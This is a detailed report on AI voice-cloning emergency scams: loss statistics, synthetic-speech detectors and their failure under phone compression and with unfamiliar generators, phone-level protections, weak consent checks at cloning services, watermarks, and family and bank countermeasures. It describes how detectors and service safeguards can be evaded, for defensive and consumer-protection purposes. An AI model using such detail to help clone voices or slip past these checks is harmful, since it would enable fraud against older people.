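Reported losses are the amounts victims told the centre they had lost, and the centre estimates that only 5% to 10% of fraud is reported. If that rate holds for emergency scams, and if victims who don't report lose about as much as those who do, reported losses of $5.7 million would imply total losses of between $57 million and $114 million. Both assumptions are doubtful, because someone who lost $19,000 may be more likely to go to the police than someone who lost $900, and someone who feels foolish for having believed a fake grandson may tell nobody.

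The categories are imprecise too. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre records more than 30 types of fraud, according to its *CAFC 2024 Annual Statistical Report*, and a call involving a fake relative, lawyer and police officer could plausibly fit more than one. Totals can also differ between publications. The top-ten list gives $28.3 million for "fraud investigator" scams in 2025, while the 2026 summary gives $37.4 million for "bank investigator fraud" in the same year. Late reports or a different definition could explain the gap. A similar adjustment could raise the total for emergency scams above $5.7 million without any change in actual losses.

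The centre counts reports and victims separately, so its data include people who recognised a fraud and lost nothing, whom interviews with victims miss. In 2025 it received 2,767 reports of extortion and counted 835 victims among them. Comparing the same two numbers for emergency scams from year to year could show whether callers were becoming more convincing. The comparison would be rough, since most people who hang up on a scammer don't report the call.

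### The FBI's US$893 million

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 complaints marked "AI Related", with losses of US$893,346,472. They account for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the US$20.9 billion in total reported losses.

The report applies the label when the information in a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a victim's suspicion is enough. If McCaw had lived in Ohio and repeated CTV's sentence in a complaint, her loss could have gone into the total. The label can also miss real cases, because a victim who never suspected a clone wouldn't mention one.

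In the FBI's report, AI-related complaints account for US$632 million of more than US$8 billion in investment scam losses. The FBI describes this as "demonstrating that many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". That may be true, but the gap would look the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

Investment scams account for 71% of the US$893 million in AI-related losses, and calls from supposed relatives account for a tiny part. The FBI counts grandparent scams as "confidence/romance" fraud, a category in which 626 of 23,159 complaints (2.7%) were labelled AI-related. Those 626 complaints involved about US$19 million in losses. In discussing that sum, the FBI adds that victims reported losing "over $5 million" to distress scams, its name for calls in which a loved one seems to be in trouble. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related total, but it is unclear from the wording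 whether the US$5 million covers only complaints that mentioned AI or all distress scams. If it covers all of them, the share linked to AI is smaller.

AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives two examples of the scams behind the US$893 million, first cloned voices in calls supposedly from relatives in trouble and then deepfakes that promote investments. It adds that older adults lost US$352 million of the total. Both figures match the FBI's, but AARP lists the smallest part of the losses first, and readers might think grandparents lost hundreds of millions to cloned voices. The AI-labelled confidence and romance losses for people of all ages come to about a twentieth of that US$352 million.

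The US$5 million surely understates what Americans lose to emergency scams. Prosecutors say that the ring in the Vermont case alone took more than US$21 million in about three years, or roughly US$7 million a year. The complaint centre deals mainly with internet crime, and a grandmother who gave cash to a courier after a call on her landline may never think of complaining there. The centre received just over 195 complaints about grandparent scams in the first nine months of 2023, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Scams at a Glance* (2025), while that ring was still making calls every day. The FBI has no figures for AI-related complaints from older people in 2023 or 2024, because it did not yet use the label, so its report can't show whether such complaints are becoming more common.

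## Automatic detection of cloned voices and safeguards in cloning tools

McCaw could judge the caller only by ear and from memory. Software can also analyse a voice, and could in principle do so during the call. Its usefulness would depend on how often it is wrong and how rare cloned calls are among the calls it checks. Other defences check what the caller says or where the call comes from, or try to stop people from making the clone.

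### How a detector works

A synthetic-speech detector is software that estimates whether the speech in a recording was generated by a machine. It usually converts a few seconds of audio into a long list of numbers. In older detectors, engineers chose what the numbers measured, such as the energy in each frequency band. Newer detectors often reuse a large neural network that has already learned patterns in speech from thousands of hours of recordings. The detectors in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), for instance, build on a Meta network with 300 million parameters. A second network, trained on labelled examples of real and synthetic speech, reduces the list to one score. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the recording.

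A low threshold catches more clones but also flags more real people. To compare detectors without arguing about where to set it, researchers report the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold $t^*$ where both kinds of mistake are equally common:

$$\text{EER}=1-H(t^*)=F(t^*)$$

As in the tests of human listeners, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate. Suppose researchers test a detector on 100 clones and 100 genuine recordings. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 4 clones and wrongly flags 12 real voices. At 0.7, it misses 8 and wrongly flags 8. The miss rate, $1 - H$, then equals $F$, so the detector's equal error rate is 8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

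Researchers find $t^*$ after the test, when they know the right answers. A phone would have to use a threshold fixed beforehand, so its error rate on an unfamiliar kind of call could be higher than the equal error rate.

### Results outside the laboratory

The baseline detector in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) had an error rate of 0.34% on ASVspoof 2019, a public benchmark of real and synthetic speech. It did much worse on two other collections, including In the Wild, which contains recordings of public figures from the internet. Errors also rose sharply when the researchers compressed the audio to low bitrates in common formats (MP3, AAC and Opus).

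| Audio | ASVspoof 2019 | In the Wild | Fake-or-Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.34% | 8.28% | 11.35% |
| 96 kilobits per second | 0.38% | 7.75% | 9.58% |
| 48 kilobits per second | 0.83% | 8.02% | 14.48% |
| 24 kilobits per second | 5.65% | 10.94% | 24.47% |
| 12 kilobits per second | 7.97% | 25.13% | 35.78% |

The bottom row is closest to a phone call, since traditional mobile calls run at about 12 kilobits per second. But none of these tests seems to have used real calls, which also lose high frequencies and sometimes drop fragments of speech.

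Compression removes some of the traces that a speech generator leaves and adds distortions that a detector can mistake for them. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, measured the effect on real and fake speech separately, using codecs that compress sound with a neural network. At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec mainly made detectors worse at recognising real speech, while X-Codec had more effect on their recognition of fakes. On a phone, the first kind of error would trigger warnings about real relatives on poor connections, and the second would let cloned voices through.

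Unfamiliar generators are at least as big a problem. A detector learns the faults of the generators in its training data, and a new generator may have different ones. One detector in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* had an equal error rate of 9% on the test set of ASVspoof 5, a newer benchmark. Its error rate was 33% on speech from generators that use neural codecs, as many current cloning tools do. Retraining it on codec-based speech cut the 33% to 11% but raised its error rate on ASVspoof 5 to 52%, which is no better than guessing.

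Neural codecs also create a problem that more training may not fix. A cloning tool can use a codec to produce fake speech, and a phone service could use the same codec to transmit real speech. A detector trained to treat the codec's traces as a sign of fakery will then be more likely to flag genuine callers. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* reports signs of this in detectors trained to label codec-processed speech as fake. In one case, the average error on internet recordings that had been through neural codecs fell from 23.5% to 19.2%, but the error on the same recordings under ordinary compression at 12 kilobits per second rose from 25.1% to 27.0%.

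Results depend heavily on the detector, even on the same collection of recordings. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), AASIST, a well-known detector, had an equal error rate of 37.6% on the In the Wild recordings after training on only 20 speakers. A much simpler method, based on the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, had a slightly lower error rate of 34.7%. That resonance survives compression fairly well, but the paper recommends the method only for analysis or as an aid to other detectors. A vendor's claim of "99% accuracy" therefore means little unless the vendor says which generators and what kind of audio the test used.

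A phone could instead compare the caller's voice with stored recordings of Mike. But according to Yang and colleagues, speaker-recognition systems that do very well on matched benchmarks may become much less accurate in other conditions. Some developers also train cloning software to score well on such comparisons, so a good clone might pass more easily than Mike would when he has a cold.

### Why most alerts would be false

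Suppose a much better detector existed, one that caught 95% of clones with a false alarm rate of 1%, and that one call in 10,000 used a clone. (The true share is unknown.) Among a million calls there would be 100 clones, and the detector would flag 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 other calls, or 9,999. If $\pi$ is the share of calls that use a clone, the share of alerts that are right is

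$$\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}=\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.9\%$$

More than 99 in 100 alerts would be about a real person. At the 25% error rate in the table, only about one alert in 3,300 would be correct. People would soon ignore the warnings. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research with older adults that identified warning fatigue as a concern in scam protection.

The detector would do far better if it checked only suspicious calls. Suppose that 1,000 of the million calls come from unknown numbers and include an urgent request for money, and that 80 of the 100 clone calls are among them. Clones would then make up 8% of the calls checked, instead of 0.01%, though these figures are invented too.

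| | Every call | Unknown callers who ask for money |
|---|---|---|
| Calls checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Clones among them | 100 | 80 |
| Clones flagged | 95 | 76 |
| Other calls flagged | 9,999 | about 9 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 89% |

Both columns use the same detector. The restriction leads to 19 more missed clones. Nearly all of these are in calls that the filter excluded, for example because the scammer made a relative's number appear on the screen. Accuracy still matters after filtering, because with a 25% error rate only about a fifth of the alerts would be right.

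By this point most of the improvement comes from the filter, which doesn't use the sound of the voice. Suppose 500 of the other 920 calls are from human impersonators. A perfect clone detector would flag none of them, and a victim might take the lack of a warning as proof that the caller was genuine. A plain scam warning on all 1,000 calls would be right for 580 of them, or 58%, including all 500 from human impersonators.

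### Warnings based on the conversation

Google's version of this idea is Scam Detection, which uses an AI model on the phone to follow a call and warn the user if the conversation resembles a scam. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who demands gift cards to complete a delivery. A demand for bail money to be handed to a courier ought to be just as recognisable, because the emergency script varies so little. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to the US Senate for the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, quotes members who had received such calls. One New York woman, like McCaw, heard a supposed grandson say "I broke my nose".

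If a scam is highly likely, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and shows a warning with a button to end the call. McCaw could have received this warning while the "lawyer" was still talking, before she went to the bank. But she might have dismissed it with the "Not a scam" button because she believed her brother was in trouble.

The feature works in Canada on the Pixel 9 and later models, according to Google's support page *Use Scam Detection*. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reported in December that it also works on some Samsung Galaxy phones in Canada. It is off by default, so users have to know about it and turn it on. Google warns that it is "not 100% accurate", but the support page gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, so users cannot do the calculation above.

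Google's announcement *New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) cites an evaluation published by the security firm Leviathan as showing that Android has the highest level of built-in scam protection. However, a ranking of phones doesn't measure how many scam calls get past the best one.

The feature raises a privacy concern because software analyses a private conversation. Google says all of the processing happens on the phone and that the feature doesn't store the audio or transcript or send them anywhere. The phone also beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes afterwards so that the other person knows the feature is on. When the feature was in testing, the technology news site 9to5Google noted that it does not automatically screen calls from saved contacts. This excludes most family conversations, but a scammer who fakes a contact's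 number could also avoid screening. Bhatti and colleagues cite research that found users have misperceptions about AI scam-call detection on phones.

Other new protections would have done little for McCaw. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October update aimed partly at callers who pose as banks. The December update stops people from opening a phone's developer settings during a call with an unknown contact. This helps against scammers who want control of the phone, but McCaw's callers wanted cash.

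Phones can also screen a caller before the owner answers. Google's *9 Pixel features for even easier phone calls* lists Call Screen as available in Canada, and Sharma writes that on the newest Pixels in the United States it can now ask follow-up questions when a caller is vague. This should deter automated calls. But a scammer who responds "It's Mike, I've been in an accident" would give McCaw the same reason to pick up as the real Mike would.

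### Checking the phone instead of the voice

In June 2026 Google introduced fake call detection, which covers calls that appear to come from saved contacts. The Ukrainian news report *Google запускає функцію виявлення фальшивих дзвінків для захисту від ШІ шахрайства* (Сизов, 2026) explains that when a contact calls, their phone silently sends a confirmation to the recipient's phone. If the confirmation is missing, the recipient's phone checks with the contact's real phone whether it is making a call. If it is not, the recipient sees a warning that recommends hanging up.

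The check doesn't analyze the voice, so it works equally well against a human impersonator and a clone, however good the clone is. It is also on by default. But it works only if both people have Google's phone app on Android 12 or later and the scammer fakes a number the recipient has saved. It could have helped McCaw only if her screen had shown Mike's number.

Sharma reports that Google had flagged more than a million suspected fake calls by December, but doesn't say how many were real scams. As the base-rate example shows, the number of alerts alone is little evidence of accuracy. Checking with the contact's own phone should still produce far fewer false alarms than judging the sound of a voice.

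Since November 30, 2021, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission, the national telecom regulator, has required carriers to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to authenticate caller ID on networks that carry calls as internet data. The caller's carrier attaches a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's carrier checks that nobody has altered it.

The signature includes one of three grades. An "A" means the carrier knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number. A "B" means it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed that right. A "C" means it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

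None of the grades identifies the person speaking. A scammer calling from a phone line he rents can get an "A" because the number is his, and so can someone who has stolen Mike's phone. The system makes it harder to display Mike's number falsely, but McCaw's caller may not have tried to, since people in trouble often call from somebody else's phone.

Landlines, where many grandparents take these calls, get the least protection. Google's warnings run on certain mobile phones, and traditional landline equipment can't carry a STIR/SHAKEN signature, so landline users have to rely on their carrier or a separate device. Telus, one of Canada's large carriers, offers Call Control, which makes unrecognised callers press a digit before the phone rings. This stops automated dialling, but a human scammer can press the digit and get through.

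A carrier could run a clone detector or a conversation check on its own network, which would cover every landline. But the carrier would then be analysing its customers' calls centrally, without the privacy protection of keeping the audio on the phone.

### What cloning companies check

Most ordinary users would clone a voice with a commercial service, whose operator can ask for proof of the speaker's consent. In 2025 Consumer Reports tested six such services by trying to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* summarises the result, and Brookman gives the details.

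| Service | Check on the speaker's consent | Name or email enough to open an account? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or similar | No |
| Speechify | Tick a box or similar | Yes |
| PlayHT | Tick a box or similar | Yes |
| Lovo | Tick a box or similar | Yes |
| Descript | Record a set statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Record a set phrase | No |

The researchers easily cloned the employee's voice with the first four services. Requiring a recorded statement is a better safeguard than a checkbox, because a scammer with a holiday video of Mike doesn't have a recording of him reading the statement. But IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that Consumer Reports thought people could easily get around Descript's version.

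Consumer Reports does not seem to have repeated the test, but newer evidence suggests that at least one service has changed little. On July 27, 2026, about three days before McCaw's call, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, filed a complaint about Speechify with US regulators. The group alleges that the service can clone a voice from seconds of audio while relying on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox". No regulator is reported to have ruled on the complaint.

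ElevenLabs now describes much stronger protection than Consumer Reports found. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), a page last updated in October, lists a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. A scammer with a video of Mike should fail this check because the scammer's own voice won't match. The company doesn't say there whether every clone has to pass the check, which matters more than how good the check is.

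ElevenLabs also blocks clones of politicians, celebrities and other widely recognised people. This protects voters from faked recordings of candidates, but it doesn't protect a private person like Mike, whose voice is useful to scammers only because his sister knows it.

A service can also refuse to produce suspicious sentences. Consumer Reports recommends blocking phrases that are common in scams, and ElevenLabs says its automated systems can block some content before anyone hears it. The opening line of an emergency scam is hard to block this way, because "I've been in an accident" could also appear in a novel or safety video. But PlayHT generated speech even from the more obvious scam scripts that Bhatti and colleagues used in their listening experiment.

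### Watermarks and tracing

Some safeguards work only after someone has made the audio. For example, a cloning tool can add a watermark to its output, a pattern too faint for people to notice but that matching software can find later. ElevenLabs adopted Google's SynthID watermark in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). Anyone can check a recording with the company's free Audio Detector.

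A watermark avoids much of the guesswork of ordinary detection because the software looks for a known signal rather than a generator's faults. But somebody needs a recording to check, and most people don't record calls from relatives. The watermark would also have to remain detectable after transmission over the phone. A missing watermark is no evidence that a voice is human, because the caller may have used a different company's tool or a clone without a watermark.

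ElevenLabs says it can also trace audio back to the account that made it. This would give the police a link between a voice and a customer, which they rarely have in an emergency scam. How useful the link is depends on what the company knows about the customer. If an account requires only an email address, the trace leads only to that address, which is why Consumer Reports wants companies to collect credit card details as well. Scammers can use stolen cards, but even a stolen card gives investigators another record to follow.

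### Models that anyone can download

All of these safeguards depend on a company controlling access to the software. But anyone can download some voice-cloning models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, and run them on their own computer without an account. No company then sees the voice sample or the text, and a capable user can remove any watermark or consent check the developers included in the code.

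A company can close an account or improve its checks overnight, but copies of these models that people have already downloaded will keep working.

Checks at commercial services still make cloning harder for a scammer with little technical skill, and they can leave evidence when someone misuses a popular tool. They are less effective against organised crews like those in the Vermont and Taipei cases, because such a crew would need only one person who can install a downloaded model.

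## Checks by families and banks that can stop the payment

An ordinary call to her brother's own phone ended the fraud against McCaw. Foran gives the usual advice to call the relative on a trusted number, agree on a code word that only the family knows, and never let anyone come to your home for money. Other common tips are to ask the caller a private question, ignore unknown numbers and keep your voice off social media. Some of this advice is much better than the rest, and hardly anyone has tested any of it.

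### Ringing the relative on a known number

In a call-back, the target hangs up and calls the relative on a number she already has. A faked caller ID affects only incoming calls, so if McCaw dials Mike's number herself, the network connects her to Mike's phone. She doesn't have to judge the voice, so the check works equally well against a clone and a human impersonator. The FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, advises "Don't trust the voice" and suggests trying other relatives or friends if the person can't be reached.

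The phone number used to check a caller's story must not come from the caller. AARP reports that Gary Schildhorn called a number given to him by a fake lawyer and reached people posing as court officials. After several calls in quick succession, he believed he had two hours to wire US$9,000 for his son's bail. He said he had no chance to think until the calls stopped and he was driving to the bank. He then called his daughter-in-law, and soon his son told him on a video call that it was a scam.

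Some callers prevent a call-back by keeping the target on the line. *The Worst Day of My Life*, Del Mastro's (2026) written testimony to a US Senate committee, describes a kidnapping hoax in Martinez, California, on May 14, 2026. A man told Del Mastro he had her daughter, then put on a crying voice that she recognised as her daughter's. He stayed on the line for five and a half hours and warned her that she would not see her daughter again if they lost touch. She and her husband sent US$5,400 to Mexico in four transfers from shop counters. The caller then said he had released her daughter outside a Walmart. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she rang her daughter, who answered from work.

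KRDO, a Colorado news station, suggests that people who get calls like this text the relative, use another person's phone, or contact someone who would know where the relative is. Del Mastro's husband was with her for much of the day, so a silent text from his phone might have reached their daughter. But a couple who think a kidnapper can hear and perhaps see them might be too afraid to try it.

A check by phone also depends on the relative answering. The Spokesman-Review's *His daughter called him crying* describes a similar hoax in March 2026 against Mark Young, a 75-year-old retired police officer in Washington state. The caller controlled him by phone for 30 hours. At a hotel in Boise, Young slipped down to the lobby and called his wife, who was away on business, from the hotel's phone, but her phone was off and her voicemail was full.

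No published trial seems to have measured how often call-backs stop a payment. The case for them is strong but rests mainly on how they work: a scammer would need control of the relative's phone or number to defeat one. The main difficulty is getting a frightened person to make the call.

### Code words

Families can agree in advance on a code word to prove identity. The person who receives the call asks for it, and a caller who has only copied a voice won't know it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026), a Fortune article, describes research by Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices and persuasion. She finds that people are more inclined to believe a voice whose timbre resembles that of someone they know. A familiar voice therefore makes people less careful when they need to be more careful, so Hyun recommends a second proof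 of identity that doesn't depend on sound.

Hyun suggests a code that only two people share. In *Testimony of Paul Benda*, a statement to the same Senate committee, Benda (2026) says the American Bankers Association prefers a password for the whole family. A single family password is easier to remember, but more people can reveal it, and if someone does, the whole family has to learn a new one.

A code word can fail if the family forgets it within months of agreeing on it. The target may also give it away, for instance by asking "Is it still pineapple?", or a scammer may get it by calling another relative first. A caller who doesn't know the word can make an excuse, such as claiming a concussion as well as a broken nose, and a loving sister may feel cruel for insisting on it. In the California hoax, Del Mastro heard her "daughter" only briefly before the man took the phone back, so she would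 have had to ask him to pass on a request for the code word.

A real relative may also forget the word, so a right answer is stronger evidence than a wrong one. If real relatives forget it in one emergency out of five and scammers get it right one time in 200 (both numbers are invented), a missing word is about five times as likely from a scammer as from the relative. That makes it better evidence than a voice that sounds slightly wrong. A correct word is 160 times as likely from the relative. Someone who hears the right word can be fairly confident that the caller is real, but someone who doesn't should hang up and ring back.

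For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025) ran six focus groups with 37 residents of an American independent-living facility, aged 70 to 94. Many had already agreed on code words with their families, and participants thought such shared knowledge protected them well. The researchers point out that it helps only someone who already finds the call suspicious, and McCaw doesn't mention being suspicious. A family could avoid this problem by using the code word for every request for money, so that nobody has to feel doubtful or rude before asking for it.

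The focus groups recorded opinions and did not test whether code words work. No published experiment seems to have tested this with older adults under realistic pressure. Researchers could give families a code word, stage a scam call some months later, and count how many people remember to ask for it.

### Private questions

Relatives can ask a caller a private question without preparing it in advance. One woman in the focus groups heard a caller say "grandma, you don't know my name?" She replied that she had three grandsons and asked which one he was, and he hung up. Her question worked partly because she refused to give him a name.

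Scammers can find the answers to many questions that seem private. Benda notes that criminals can learn the names of relatives, and details of a recent trip or a medical condition, from social media, obituaries, data brokers and stolen account data. A reader who commented on the FTC's page added that confirming or correcting a guess gives the scammer more information. When a caller told another commenter that he didn't want "grandma" to find out, the commenter asked when he had last spoken to her. He said two weeks ago, but she had been dead for several years. The answer to a question with a false assumption is harder to research than a mother's maiden name, though few people could think of such a question while frightened.

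Some callers seem well prepared. CTV News' 2023 report *'The voice was almost identical'* describes a Montreal-area grandmother whose caller used her grandson's nicknames and switched between English and Italian as he did. She realised something was wrong when the caller asked her to go to the bank, because her real grandson knew she couldn't get there. As with a code word, the person receiving the call has to ask a private question before the "lawyer" takes over.

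### Couriers, unknown numbers and recordings of your voice

Refusing to hand money to anyone at the door is a good rule because people can follow it without judging whether the caller is genuine. Canadian courts don't send couriers to collect bail, so the rule should never block a real bail payment. But it doesn't help if the scammer asks for the money another way, as happened to Del Mastro and Young, who both sent theirs from shop counters. A broader rule would cover those payments too. One commenter on the FTC's page has told her family and friends that she won't send money because of a phone call, whoever is asking.

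Ignoring calls from unknown numbers prevents the conversation with a scammer. A man in LaRubbio's focus groups followed his grandson's advice that if a call is important, the caller will leave a message. Others had missed time-sensitive medical notices this way, and a relative who really is in trouble may have to borrow a phone and call from an unknown number. Scammers can also leave messages. Another FTC commenter got a voicemail from someone who sounded like her friend and claimed to be locked up in Mexico. She called her friend, who was at work. A message is still safer than a live call because the scammer can't respond to the listener's doubts or stop them from calling someone else.

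Keeping recordings off social media is the weakest of the usual tips. Scammers may still get the few seconds they need from a voicemail greeting or a crank call, and a human impersonator needs no recording. Following the tip also protects only a person's own voice, so McCaw could have deleted every video of herself and left Mike's voice online. Young's family still doesn't know where the callers could have got a recording of his daughter. Limiting public posts about who is related to whom might help more, because scammers need that information whether or not they clone a voice.

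### Whether warnings and training help

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* describes a test in which researchers contacted older adults in the name of a fictitious agency about a possible breach of their retirement benefits. Most, 68.5%, did not engage. Another 15.1% engaged but seemed wary and gave no information, while 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of those gave personal information. A stranger from an agency is, however, much easier to ignore than a brother who sounds in pain. Awareness of scams was among the factors associated with vulnerability, but this doesn't prove that raising awareness would protect people.

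Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of warning letters. *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) studied older Americans who had already paid mail scammers. One group got a single letter from the US Postal Inspection Service telling them that they had paid a scammer, might be targeted again, and should look for certain signs. A second group got the letter and five more mailings, two weeks apart, and a control group got nothing. The campaign significantly reduced repeat victimisation. The trial measured behaviour and not only knowledge, which is rare in this field. But the recipients had weeks to absorb the letters, and an emergency scam may be over in an afternoon.

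Larger trials often measure recognition instead. In *ShieldUp!* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a scam-awareness game for about 15 minutes, watch awareness videos and read tips, or play an unrelated game. They tested everyone's ability to tell scams from genuine situations before and after, and again 21 days later. Someone could do well on such a test and still panic when a caller sounds like their grandson sobbing. *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, a review of the research, notes that studies have largely ignored how long training keeps working in older people. It describes practice in decision-making as more promising than lessons on spotting particular clues.

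### The teller as a second check

Bank staff have an advantage over the customer because they haven't heard the voice. They also see many customers, so they may recognise a story that is new to the victim.

The main evidence on training bank staff comes from BankSafe, a programme AARP developed for tellers and other front-line employees. In 2018, AARP and Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology ran a six-month pilot with 1,816 employees from 82 banks and credit unions, comparing trained staff with an untrained group. According to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019), each trained employee saved customers an average of US$865, compared with US$70 for each untrained employee. In total, the trained group stopped US$900,915 from leaving accounts, and the untrained group stopped US$54,384. Trained staff also reported more than four times as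 many suspected cases.

One case may account for much of the difference in money. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists among the results a single customer who avoided losing US$500,000. The published totals and averages imply about 1,040 trained employees and 780 untrained ones. If the US$500,000 belongs to the trained group's total, removing it leaves

$$\frac{900{,}915-500{,}000}{1{,}040}\approx \text{US\$}385$$

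per trained employee, which is still more than five times the US$70. The rise in reported cases doesn't depend on one large sum, so it is probably the sturdier result. The pilot covered every kind of financial exploitation, including theft by relatives, and AARP was evaluating its own product. It can't show how many emergency scams a trained teller would catch.

The Canadian Bankers Association told Global News that bank employees already learn "to ask probing questions" about unusual transactions. In St. Marys, Ontario, a teller's questions stopped an 83-year-old woman from sending $10,000 to free a supposed grandson from a Toronto jail, according to CTV News' *Bank teller in St. Marys saves senior from scammers*. In CTV News' *Toronto woman loses $8,000 to 'grandparent scam'*, a son says staff at his mother's bank should have recognised what he calls a "letter-for-letter" example of the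 fraud.

A warning can also work without catching the customer in a lie. In a 2023 case retold by Futurism, Ruth Card, 73, and her husband believed that their grandson Brandon needed bail. They withdrew $3,000, the most they could get at one bank, and went to another for more. A manager there told them that another customer had received a similar call, in a voice that turned out to be fake. This gave them another explanation for the call they had just received, which is probably more persuasive than a general poster about fraud. The first bank's limit also helped, since it sent them to the second. Another Canadian couple in the same article, the parents of Benjamin Perkin, went to their bank after a fake lawyer asked for $21,000. They sent the money in Bitcoin and lost it.

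### Cover stories

Benda told the Senate committee that criminals sometimes coach bank customers to lie about why they are making a payment, or to distrust the employee trying to help them.

KFF Health News' *Banks Are Becoming Bulwarks Against Scams for Vulnerable Seniors* describes a 76-year-old Rhode Island woman who believed she was cooperating with a police investigation. The caller told her to move about US$250,000 out of an investment account and say her family was buying real estate. The plan collapsed when her adviser asked for more information on the property, which didn't exist. The caller then sent her to her bank for US$70,000 in cash from a home-equity line of credit. The teller said the branch didn't give out that much and quietly messaged the manager, who had known the woman for years and took her into an office to talk.

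Details or a document are harder to prepare in advance than a reason, but bank staff won't ask for a document every time someone wants a few thousand dollars. KFF Health News reports that, more recently, an older woman withdrew US$9,000 for a kitchen renovation and nobody spotted anything wrong. The money went to a scammer.

Staff may also miss distress that a customer's cover story doesn't hide. On an AARP podcast, Marlene Betesh, who believed criminals were after her savings, recalls telling bank employees she was too much of "a wreck" to count her own cash, and says they counted it for her and handed it over.

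### Delays and trusted contacts

A hold on a payment gives the customer time to call someone. About half of US states let financial institutions refuse or hold suspicious transactions, and American brokerage firms have been able to hold older investors' transactions since 2022. Benda wants Congress to protect banks from liability when they delay a payment in good faith. Delays should work especially well against emergency scams because the scammer's story has a deadline. If Mike is supposedly spending the night in jail, holding the payment until the next afternoon gives his sister a day in which he might call her for another reason and expose the scam.

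A delay at the bank stopped Young's second payment, but he had already wired US$13,000. When his bank card stopped working, he had to drive back to his branch in Pullman for another US$17,000. He handed the assistant manager, Alex Navarro, a note explaining the kidnapping. Navarro could tell that the caller was listening, so he pretended to ring the card department while he texted colleagues for help. Then he pretended to count out the US$17,000, putting down pieces of paper to imitate the sound of banknotes, until a police officer arrived. The officer reached Young's wife and, through her, the daughter, who was safe at home.

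Banks can also involve someone the customer trusts. American brokerage firms must ask each investor to name a trusted contact, but the investor can decline. AARP's *Scam Declined* describes how employees of a Missouri bank worked with a long-time customer's children to stop a US$25,000 transfer.

A relative who can see the account may be even faster. In the summer of 2023, Jessica Di Palma of the Montreal area noticed that her 73-year-old mother had withdrawn $10,000, and phoned her. The callers had posed as the RCMP and then as Di Palma's son, Milan, who seemed to be asking for bail. They had ordered the grandmother to tell no one, and she was reluctant to explain even to her daughter. After speaking to the real Milan, she still had doubts because she couldn't understand how the other voice had sounded so much like his. She never handed over the money. Di Palma was able to intervene because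 she saw the withdrawal before a courier came, which didn't depend on her mother suspecting a scam. A text alert for large withdrawals could also notify a relative, if the customer agrees to share it.

These checks don't cover payments made outside a bank branch. The caller told Del Mastro to keep her phone on and not to talk in the shops, which made it hard for a clerk to learn anything from her.

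### The customer's right to the money

One objection to bank checks is that the money belongs to the customer. Pamela Teaster, who directs the Virginia Tech centre that studied BankSafe, told KFF Health News that banks used to reason that adults have the capacity to make poor choices and should be free to make them. Interrogating every 75-year-old who wants cash would be insulting and could delay a payment needed in a real emergency. AARP (2024) found that 92% of American adults aged 50 and over want bank staff trained to recognise and stop exploitation, but someone who wants this may still object when a teller refuses them their own savings.

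The objection is strongest against an outright refusal and much weaker against a question, a specific warning or an offer to wait while the customer makes a call. A woman who wants to rescue her brother is acting reasonably by her own standards, but she has false information about where he is. Helping her check it serves the purpose she came to the bank for. A short hold is harder to justify because it overrides her request, but the bank can lift it by the next day, while a cash payment to a courier usually can't be reversed.

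### McCaw's two payments

The same checks can be set against the sequence that McCaw described.

| Moment | Check | What it would have needed | Money still safe at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone rings | Leave it to voicemail | An unfamiliar number on the screen | $12,250 |
| "Mike" describes the crash | Code word or private question | A reason to ask before the "lawyer" took over | $12,250 |
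| The "lawyer" wants bail | Call-back | A chance to hang up, and Mike answering | $12,250 |
| First withdrawal, $6,000 | Teller's questions or warning | Staff who recognised the pattern | $12,250 |
| The courier arrives | Refuse the collection | Knowing that courts don't collect bail this way | $12,250 |
| "Mike" is being sued | Call-back | The same as before | $6,250 |
| Second withdrawal, $6,250 | Questions, a hold or a trusted contact | Staff who saw both withdrawals together | $6,250 |
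| The second collection | Refuse the collection | The same as before | $6,250 |

Most of these checks required McCaw to doubt a man she believed was her injured brother, and the script left her little reason or time to do so. As far as is known, nobody had told her that a voice could be copied or that bail doesn't work this way, so it would be unfair to read the table as a list of her mistakes.

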